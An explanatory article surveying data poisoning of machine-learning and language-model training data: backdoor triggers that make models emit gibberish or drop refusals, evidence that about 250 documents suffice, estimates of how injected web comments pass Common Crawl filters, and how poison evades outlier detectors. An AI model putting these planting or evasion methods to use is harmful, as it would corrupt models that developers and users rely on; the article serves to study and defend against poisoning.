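# Data cleaning as a defence against untrusted training data: its limits and the alternatives

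## Untrusted training data and the ways to defend against it

Data poisoning means placing or altering training data to change what the trained model does. Developers write very few of the examples their machine-learning models learn from. They collect text and images from the public web, pay contractors for labels and demonstrations, and sometimes train on what their own users type. Anyone who can write to one of those sources has some chance of influencing the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms.

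Traditional computer security uses firewalls, passwords and access controls to keep outsiders out of a system. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that dataset builders, by contrast, often take in data from outsiders. An outsider can act passively, by leaving corrupted data on the web for a crawler to collect, or actively, by sending it directly to a system that gathers data, such as a chatbot or a spam filter.

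The obvious response to untrusted training data is to clean it by finding the bad examples in a collected set and removing or rewriting them. How well cleaning has to work depends on how much damage one missed example can do, which depends on how models learn.

### How one example moves a model

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training needs a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model does on one example: how little probability it gave to the correct label, say, or to the word that actually came next. Write ℓ(w, z) for the loss on example z when the parameters are w. The gradient ∇ℓ(w, z) is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The training program then makes an update, a small step against the slope:

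w_new = w − η ∇ℓ(w, z)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The program repeats this over the whole training set, often several times.

The step lowers the loss on z, but it moves parameters that the model also uses for everything else. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, worked out the side effect. For a small step, the loss on some other example z′ falls by roughly

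η ∇ℓ(w, z′) · ∇ℓ(w, z)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the results. In a toy model with two parameters and a learning rate η of 0.1, if z has gradient (2, −1) and z′ has gradient (1, 1), the product is 1, so a training step on z lowers the loss on z′ by about 0.1. If z instead has gradient (−2, −1), the product is −3, and a step on z raises the loss on z′ by about 0.3. An attacker looks for examples whose gradients align with the gradient for the behaviour they want.

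Real training programs average the gradients of a batch of b examples, so each example contributes 1/b of the step, regardless of the size of the training set. A corpus ten times larger adds more updates before and after a given document's step, but these cancel the document's effect only to the extent that their gradients oppose it. If the poison concerns a phrase that clean documents never contain, the clean data may do little to reverse its effect.

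The formula only approximates an example's influence. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines that influence exactly, as the change in the final loss on a chosen test point when the example is left out of one update and the rest of training runs as before. Measuring this for every example would take far too much computation, so people usually rely on estimates that assume the plain update above. But developers train almost all modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that also uses past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Correcting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true influence from 0.48 to 0.84 in one test on the small language model GPT-2. On the larger Llama 3.2-1B, at the highest learning rate tried, even the corrected estimate reached only 0.28. The formula therefore explains well enough why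 a single example can matter, but it does not reliably identify which examples did.

### Honest errors and chosen data

Every large dataset contains mistakes. Annotators misread instructions, and automatic labelling introduces different errors. Random labelling mistakes do less harm than mistakes that follow a pattern, because the gradients from random mistakes point in many directions and partly cancel.

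Pruthi and colleagues measured a fairly realistic case on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave 10% of the 50,000 training images the wrong label that an already trained model scored highest for each image. Accuracy on test images fell from 93.4% to 87.0%, a modest drop considering that the network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including most of the 5,000 wrong ones. The mistakes were also fairly easy to find. When the researchers ranked the training images by how much each one influenced its own loss, the top fifth of the list contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images.

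An attacker can choose examples that all push the model in the same direction, so far fewer are needed to do harm than with accidental errors. These examples can also look ordinary, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, will choose them to get past it. A model that tolerates 10% accidental errors may still fail with a tiny fraction of that amount of poison, so tests on noisy labels give little assurance against poisoning.

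### What attackers aim for

Availability poisoning, also called indiscriminate poisoning, lowers a model's accuracy across the board until the model is useless. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early example against SpamBayes, an email filter, in which messages labelled as spam but full of words from legitimate mail taught the filter to reject legitimate mail. Flipping labels, the crudest method, may require changing a large share of the training set. Developers can also usually see the damage in the accuracy figures they already track.

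Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs without changing the rest. One attack made a speech recogniser misidentify a particular digit when a particular person said it. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls such attacks insidious because overall accuracy barely changes. It also criticises the practice of reporting average success rates, which hide how much harder some targets are than others. An attacker can also target a whole group of inputs with shared features. For this variant, Vassilev and colleagues report an impossibility result, a proof of limits on what any defence can achieve.

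A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. BadNets, the best-known early demonstration, dates from 2017. The attack added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. In text, the trigger can be a word, a sentence or a writing style, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The planted behaviour might be producing gibberish or complying with a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the input at the time of use. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because those tests do not contain the trigger.

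*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts backdoors as one kind of targeted attack, while NIST's taxonomy lists them separately. Treating them separately is more useful for judging defences, because a method that searches for triggers can't detect an attack that doesn't use them.

Poisoning can also make a different attack easier. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work in which it helped attackers find out whether a given record was in the training set.

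### Poison with correct labels

Poisoned data need not contain anything false for a careful reader to spot. In clean-label poisoning, each poisoned example looks correctly labelled. The attacker supplies the input, and someone else honestly labels it. This is how labelling works in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service and antivirus software then labels it.

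A correctly labelled example can still do harm because a neural network compares inputs by internal features, which can differ from what a person sees. Suppose an attacker wants the model to mistake one particular photograph of a dog for a cat. In the feature-collision attacks that Goldblum and colleagues survey, the attacker poisons the training data with cat pictures, slightly altered so that their features inside the network lie close to those of the dog photograph. The pictures still look like cats to a person, so the label "cat" is correct. By training on them, the model learns to classify inputs with similar features as cats, including the dog photograph.

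These attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that also control the labels. But checking the labels, however carefully, will not reveal them.

### The threat model

A threat model is the defender's set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. Claims that a defence works mean little without one.

The first part is the attacker's access, which may let them add new examples, alter existing ones, or both, with or without control of the labels. Some attackers can also tamper with the training code or the finished model, but data cleaning doesn't prevent that. The second part is the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training settings; NIST's definition also includes adaptive attacks. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing, though they may be able to query the model. Gray-box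 attacks fall in between: the attacker might know the design but not the parameters. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test defences against the worst case. It seems the right assumption for a defence that developers will publish or reuse.

Researchers state the attacker's budget either as the poison count, k, which is the number of poisoned examples, or as the poison share, ε, which is their fraction of the training set. For a fixed dataset, either can be calculated from the other, but if the dataset grows while k stays the same, ε falls.

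If 1,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000 are poisoned, then k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1%. Suppose the developer then collects ten times as much text. If the attacker's budget is a share of the corpus, they must plant 10,000 documents to keep up, so growth makes the attack harder. If the budget is a count, they still have 1,000 documents, which are now 0.01% of the corpus and may or may not be enough. Much early work on language models assumed a fixed share, which suggested that scale was a defence. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead assumed an attacker who can alter a fixed number of examples in any way and wants the backdoor to stay hidden. About 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried. A guarantee in terms of ε can therefore look better as a corpus grows, even though the attack is no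 harder to carry out.

### Where bad data gets in

Language models are trained in stages, and each stage has its own data suppliers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text using a very large general corpus, mostly from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). To collect that much text, developers must draw on many sources, and an attacker needs to compromise only one of them.

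Post-training comes next. In fine-tuning, the model learns from example instructions and good answers. Outside contractors often write these, and an attacker might infiltrate the contractors, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of web poisoning. The next stage uses preference data: people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores become the reward in further training. Poison at this stage can install a phrase that switches off the main model's refusals for anyone who types it. Post-training sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so people can check much more of them, but the same k poisoned examples make up a larger share of the data.

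User feedback is the oldest route for poisoning and has the clearest real cases. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, let it learn from conversations, and took it down in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in an attempt to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify the family. In all three cases the attackers acted after the first release and relied on the system continuing to learn. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world and lists few documented incidents. The short list is weaker evidence that backdoors are rare, because a successful backdoor gives nobody a reason to report it.

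### Remove, limit or repair

A developer can act before, during or after training.

Before training, defenders can choose which sources and documents to include, which is called data curation, and then clean what remains by removing bad examples. One early cleaning method tested each example in turn and dropped it if adding it lowered the model's accuracy. During training, defenders can limit the influence of bad examples without identifying them all, an approach known as robust learning. They might ignore the examples with the highest loss, or train many models on separate pieces of the data and combine their predictions by vote. After training, they can inspect the model for signs of a backdoor and try to remove it, for example by further training on data they trust.

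Removing poisoned data is attractive because poison that never reaches the model cannot hurt it. But removal also requires the most from the defender, who has to tell bad examples from good ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data, so every filter depends on an assumption about what poison looks like.

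Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the fraction of poisoned examples it catches. The false positive rate is the fraction of clean examples it wrongly flags. Suppose a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and a developer runs it on the corpus from the earlier example, before and after the corpus grows tenfold.

| | Original corpus | Ten times larger, same count | Ten times larger, same share |
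|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Poisoned documents (k) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Poison share (ε) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Poison caught | 900 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Poison missed | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean documents flagged | 9,990 | 99,990 | 99,900 |
| Poison among all flagged documents | 8.3% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The filter is equally good in all three columns. In the middle column, though, a team would have to read about 100,000 documents to confirm its 900 catches by hand. It could instead delete everything flagged, but that would remove 1% of the clean text, and the loss would probably fall hardest on unusual genuine material, such as rare languages or odd formats. Either way, the filter's 90% recall leaves 100 poisoned documents in the training set, which is too few for an attack that needs 500 but enough for one that needs 50. A stricter threshold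 would catch some of those 100 but also flag more clean text.

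## Why large training sets cannot be checked by hand or by ordinary filters

Pretraining corpora are too large for people to check by hand. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive that releases a new crawl every month. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), puts each crawl at roughly 2 billion items. Someone who checked one page a minute for 2,000 hours a year would check 120,000 pages, so a single crawl would take one person about 17,000 years. Keeping up with the monthly releases would take 200,000 full-time readers, all of whom would need to be able to recognise poisoned text.

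Checking can also fail because some image datasets are just lists of links, and the pictures behind the links can change after someone has checked them. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of one such dataset for about $60 by buying expired domains.

In federated learning, the developer never sees the training data. A central server sends the current model to many users' devices, each device computes an update from its own data, and the server averages those updates into the next version of the model. This arrangement exists to keep the data private, and inspecting the data would defeat that purpose. Every device, poisoned or not, sends back a list of numbers. The developer can look for odd updates, but an honest user with unusual data will send those too.

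Systems that keep learning from their users, as Tay did, never have a finished dataset to check. A developer can hold back new feedback until someone has reviewed it, but reviewers then have to keep up with the users, and attackers can watch how the system responds and adjust what they send next.

Hand-checking works for small post-training sets. At one example a minute, one person can read 10,000 examples in about a month. Hand-checking catches crude poison but not clean-label poison.

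### How little poison is enough

Souly and colleagues arrived at the figure of about 250 documents by pretraining 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter at each size, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

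The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder for a language model to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents produced a rise of more than 200, while 100 were too few for the attack to work. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. When the researchers halved and doubled the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes, success still depended on the number of poisoned documents.

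The pattern held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. Each poisoned example had less effect when many were in the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and each batch provides only one, however many poisoned examples it contains.

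The figure of 250 may not hold in other settings. In the pretraining experiments, the backdoors only made models produce gibberish or switch language, and the researchers did not test whether they would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since partly filled this gap with a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's command, though its main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the corpus.

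The threshold also depends on the task. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden tool call in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate, even where those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. When planning a defence, it is therefore sensible to assume that an attacker needs a few hundred to a few thousand poisoned examples, and that collecting more clean data will not raise that number much.

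Larger models may also learn more from the same poisoned data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful, so only the model changed between sizes. The harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, or code with a security hole that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

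After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the dangerous answers (p = 0.001) and more of the political bias (p = 0.022). The coding behaviour, the only one of the three with a trigger, showed the same trend, but this could have been chance (p = 0.129). In one model family, Gemma-2, the larger versions probably learned less. This is decent evidence that size makes models more susceptible to openly harmful examples, but weak evidence that it makes backdoors easier to plant.

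### Skewed data without an attacker

The Biden examples represented what Bowen and colleagues call imperfect data curation, in which nobody is attacking. Suppose a company wants a model to edit news articles and asks for training articles with a balance of political views. The collection still leans one way on some issues, and the model learns that bias. A filter for bad documents would find nothing to remove, because each article is the kind the company asked for.

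The researchers simulated this with answers written by a language model in the style of a Fox News personality. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum bias score after training on datasets containing a small share of these answers. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini but allowed the fine-tuned GPT-4o.

The web already has skews of this kind. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports finding 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora, which are large public pretraining datasets built from web crawls. In some languages with little text online, these articles make up a large share of what is available, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, points to a related problem with Russian text, which leans towards the official view where the law suppresses criticism of the state. Removing state outlets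 reduces the skew but can't supply the criticism that people were afraid to write.

### From a web comment to a training set

An attacker on the open web still has to get the poison into the corpus. Anthropic argued that this was always the harder part, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting past each stage:

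P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page kept)

Each factor after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. To measure the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced comments on archived copies with their own short texts, so that no real website was affected, and ran the pages through the processing steps of Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. The program that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments. Filtering then removed all but 5.5% of the pages. The table starts with a million attempts at randomly chosen pages.

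| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English-language check | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

About 0.13% of attempts therefore end up in the training set, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned pages in. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting.

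The figure depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. It includes pages without comments as failed attempts, but an attacker can skip those pages and would then need only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 posted comments. In a related count, however, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who chose pages blindly and posted only where no account was needed would need over 800,000 attempts.

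The test comments were also much shorter than the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, averaging 37.5 words compared with 1,680 tokens. It's far from clear that 250 short comments would have the same effect, although Graf and colleagues found in their own training runs that comment-style text could shift a model's preferences.

Buying adverts fails as a way to get text into training data, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites without asking their owners. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the adverts. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most adverts appeared, but in sealed frames whose contents are not part of the page's own text. The little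 readable text came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

### What ordinary filters look at

The filters in that pipeline removed poisoned pages at nearly the same rate as pages with ordinary comments. Of the poisoned pages that reached them, 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% of the others. The filters judge a whole page by its language, length and style, and one added comment hardly changes any of these. A test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed. The researchers had a language model revise the comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but survival did not rise significantly, as one would expect if the rest of the page decides the outcome.

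Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness when the whole document was poisoned. They collected code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds flawed material to AI companies' crawlers. By their own annotation, 66.5% of the samples had invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. The public filters built for StarCoder2, an open coding model, check things like syntax and duplication. They kept 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub.

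As a poison detector, this pipeline has a recall of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0%, so it does little better than deleting code at random. Its designers built it to remove junk rather than to detect poisoned code. The filters did better on generated filler text, keeping only 16.4% of it, until a trivial change in punctuation raised that share to 91.9%.

### What a much better filter would leave

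Suppose someone built a filter for poison with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and ran it on a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. Write N for the number of documents, k for the poison count, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Then:

- poison caught: rk = 0.99 × 250 ≈ 247
- poison missed: (1 − r)k = 0.01 × 250 = 2.5
- clean documents flagged: f(N − k) = 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000

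Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned, because clean documents are so numerous that even a tiny error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct detections. A hundred people reading a page a minute could read all the flagged documents in a month, but some of the poisoned ones would look harmless to them.

Deleting every flagged document unread would remove 0.1% of the corpus, a loss most developers could probably accept. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the pretraining experiments. So a filter this good would defeat an attacker who planted only 250 documents.

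An attacker who expects the filter will plant more. If M poisoned documents reach the filter and it catches each with probability r, then on average (1 − r)M survive. For k to survive, the attacker needs

M = k / (1 − r)

A filter with recall r therefore multiplies the number of poisoned documents an attacker must produce by 1/(1 − r). The next table applies this to an attack that needs 250 documents to survive filtering. Its last column assumes that the attacker comments on random pages and that 0.13% of attempts reach the new filter.

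| Recall | Multiplier | Poisoned documents needed | Comment attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 250 | 190,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 380,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 2,500 | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 100 | 25,000 | 19 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 250,000 | 190 million |

Most of the benefit comes at the top of the scale. A filter that catches half the poison only doubles the attacker's work, while going from 90% to 99% makes it ten times harder. Nineteen million comments is also a campaign that website owners and spam filters would have a good chance of noticing. (These are averages: with exactly 25,000 documents the attacker falls short about half the time, and would want some 11% more to succeed 95% of the time.)

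The formula makes two assumptions that a real attacker can break. One is that each poisoned document has an independent chance of passing the filter, but a filter tends to catch or miss documents written to the same pattern as a group. If it recognises the pattern, planting a hundred times as many documents achieves nothing, and if it doesn't, the original 250 get through.

It also assumes that the attacker does not adapt. Developers of open datasets publish their filters, so an attacker can test poison against them before planting it. The filters' recall on poison selected this way could be close to zero, however high it was in the developer's tests, and the multiplier would then fall back towards 1.

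Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data. A developer can therefore use a filter that the attacker has never seen, including one that did not exist when the poison went online. This argument works well for pretraining on archived text, but it is much weaker for a system that learns continually from its users, because the attacker can try again after every update.

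### Attempts so far

People are now openly trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain launched in January 2026, and Futurism quotes its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Website owners who support the project hide links in their pages, and crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of flawed data.

Zhang and colleagues traced the output of Poison Fountain and two crawler tarpits, which are programs that waste crawlers' time by trapping them in a maze of generated pages. They found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb. This count is not comparable to the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, because those all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas these tools produce filler and assorted errors. There is little reason to expect a few hundred assorted documents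 to make a model worse in general, which is called availability poisoning. Poisoning accounted for only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions discussed in the Reddit communities the researchers studied.

Some reported poisoning successes have nothing to do with training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages retrieved when the user asks a question, so it can repeat a false post that no model was trained on.

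State propaganda is the larger effort. According to investigations that *TildeOpen LLM* cites, the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently aimed more at language models than at human readers. DFRLab counted 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those pages are a very small part of the archive, but perhaps a large part of its material on some narrow topics.

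It is not known whether those pages have changed any model. DFRLab tested whether the base version of Llama 3.1 405B had memorised propaganda, but that model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed. Results for older propaganda were mixed. When given the opening of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The archive had saved only empty pages from a Chinese-linked network, because its sites, like adverts, loaded their content by script. Reproducing an article shows that a model trained on the text, but not that it gives propaganda as an answer to ordinary questions.

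Developers can block the domains of known campaigns, as the TildeOpen team did when it removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. But this does not remove the same claims published elsewhere. *SWARM* (2026) reports a test on 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained people had labelled for whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the supporting documents, because many of them were on mainstream sites. The best of the language models that judged the text itself reached an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of supporting documents caught with the share of flags that were correct. Propaganda is far rarer in a web crawl than in that test set, so the same model would raise many more false alarms there for each document it caught.

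## Finding poisoned examples as statistical outliers

Quality filters look for known faults such as repetition or broken syntax. Outlier detectors instead measure how far each example lies from the rest of the data, so they need no list of faults. The theory is that poisoned examples have to be unusual to do damage, because examples that resemble clean data should teach a model roughly what clean data would.

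Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, set out the usual procedure. The defender picks a score s(x, y) for how odd an example is. Here x is a list of numbers describing the input (for an email, how often each word appears) and y is the label. The defender calculates any averages the score needs from the whole collected set, poison included, then scores every example, discards a fixed fraction of each class from the top of the ranking, and trains on the rest. Koh and colleagues tested five scores:

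- Distance to class centre: ‖x − μ_y‖, where μ_y is the average of all examples labelled y.
- Slab: |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres of the two classes. This counts only movement along the line that joins them.
- Loss: ℓ(w, (x, y)), where w comes from training on the full, uncleaned set.
- Singular-value: ‖x − VVᵀx‖, where the columns of V are the few directions that account for at least 95% of the data's squared size. The score is the part of x that those directions leave out.
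- Nearest-neighbour: the distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

The distance and slab detectors can rank examples differently. Suppose the class centres are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and two examples are labelled as the first class. The example at (0, 3) is 3 units from its centre but has a slab score of 0, because its offset from that centre is perpendicular to the line between the two centres. The example at (2, 0) is 2 units from its centre but has a slab score of 8, because it lies halfway to the other class, where it's more likely to shift the boundary between them.

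### How poison passes for normal data

These detectors stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried. Those attacks were not designed to avoid detection, so the researchers designed three that were.

The nearest-neighbour detector is the easiest to fool. A single strange email is far from all the others, but six nearly identical strange emails each have five close neighbours, so all six get low scores. Clustering also weakens two of the other detectors. A tight cluster can create one of the main directions in the data, which the singular-value detector treats as normal. Fitting a cluster also reduces a model's total loss more than fitting one isolated example, so the cluster's loss falls during training and a detector that looks for high loss can miss it. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't help much, because small random changes make the copies differ.

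Koh and colleagues proved that bunching need not cost the attacker anything against two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression. If any set of poison within the detector's limits can produce a given model, then so can a set with only two distinct points, one for each class. (The proof takes the limits as fixed and allows fractional copies of a point.)

Bunching poisoned examples together doesn't get them past the distance and slab detectors, because a small share of poison can't move a class centre very far. But because the centres barely move, an attacker who has the clean data can predict the detectors' limits and choose the most harmful examples inside them.

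Distance limits leave an attacker a lot of room when each example has many features. Take clean data with d independent features, each with variance 1. Small deviations in every feature add up, so a typical example lies about √d from the centre, and a distance detector has to accept examples that far out. Clean examples lie in all directions, so their deviations cancel in the average. If an attacker places a share ε of the data at a single point at that distance, the average moves by ε√d. With 5,116 features and ε = 3%, that is 0.03 × 71.5, or about 2.1 standard deviations, even though no poisoned example is further out than a typical clean one. Real features are not independent, but this calculation shows why judging examples one at a time can miss their combined effect. Koh and colleagues doubt that better models of normal data would solve this, since for many distributions even a perfect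 model would let an attacker skew the averages.

Two of the three attacks try to evade the loss detector by starting from a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to learn, and choosing poison that this model fits well. If the attack works, the poison has a low loss.

With 3% poison, the attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a standard set of emails for training spam filters, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The attacker added about 124 emails to 4,137, and 750 reviews to 25,000. The defender discarded 5% of each class, which would have removed nearly all the poison if the detectors had ranked the poisoned examples as the most anomalous. The error reported for each attack is the one under whichever detector limited the damage most.

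The models were linear support vector machines, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. Without the test set, the best attack on Enron still caused 19% error. When the defender used a different loss function or a less exact training algorithm than the attacker had planned for, the loss detector reduced the damage considerably, but the other four detectors did not. The attacks were less effective on two image datasets with only two classes. 3% is a very large share of a web corpus to poison, so the result is most relevant to smaller datasets that outsiders can add to, such as those for spam filters.

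### Newer attacks on regression

Koh and colleagues' attacker knew which five detectors to expect. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that an attacker can do without this knowledge. They studied regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and maximises

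α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

The weight α ranges from 0 to 1, and lower values make the attack stealthier. The risk term favours points about one typical prediction error away from the line fitted to the clean data, where many clean points also lie.

The researchers tested three defences on four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use. TRIM repeatedly fits the model to the examples with the lowest loss, Huber regression gives large errors less weight, and SEVER looks for outliers among the gradients. For each defence they reported the percentage by which it reduced test error, so a negative figure means the defence increased the error.

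At α = 0.1, the stealthiest setting, the figure was negative for most defences. Even at α = 1, when the attacker ignored detection, some defences helped only while the poison share was below about 15%. A simple example with one input shows how a defence can do harm. TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones, so poison made up a larger share of the remaining data. Most defences also failed to protect neural networks against stealthy poison, so the weakness is not confined to linear models.

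A stealthier attack needs more poisoned points, because each one does less damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think that attackers can often insert enough of them in industry, where many sensors come from the same supplier and share the same security flaw. They also propose a defence, BayesClean, which rejects points according to where they fall within the model's estimate of its uncertainty. They found that it improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisoned points. Unlike most of the other defences, it doesn't require the developer to know what fraction of the data is poisoned.

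### Looking inside the network

The detectors that Koh and colleagues tested work directly on the input features. In images, raw pixels vary so much that a small trigger barely stands out. A neural network converts its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations or representations. Training pushes the network to amplify whatever helps it predict the label, and in data that contains a backdoor, the trigger helps a great deal.

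*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to look for poisoned examples by clustering a network's activations, without any trusted data. One test case was a set of road signs in which stop signs with a sticker were labelled "speed limit". The poisoned network classifies these as speed-limit signs, as it does genuine ones, but for a different reason, and the researchers expected the difference to show in the activations.

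Activation clustering first trains a network on all the data. It then runs every training example through the network, records the activations of the last hidden layer, groups them by label and compresses each example's activations to ten numbers. Finally, it splits each group in two with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points together.

The algorithm returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether either one is poison. Chen and colleagues had most success retraining the network without the suspect cluster, then using it to classify the removed examples. The retrained network classified most genuine examples correctly but usually assigned poisoned ones to their original class. Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70/30 at worst, while poison usually formed a small cluster of its own.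 The defender can also measure how well separated the clusters are, though this was less reliable.

The clustering separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly for handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. On the digits, with 10% poison, clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. But these tests were fairly easy for the method, because poison made up 10% to 33% of the affected class and all of it had wrong labels. The network had therefore already learned to tell the poisoned images' true class apart from the class on their labels.

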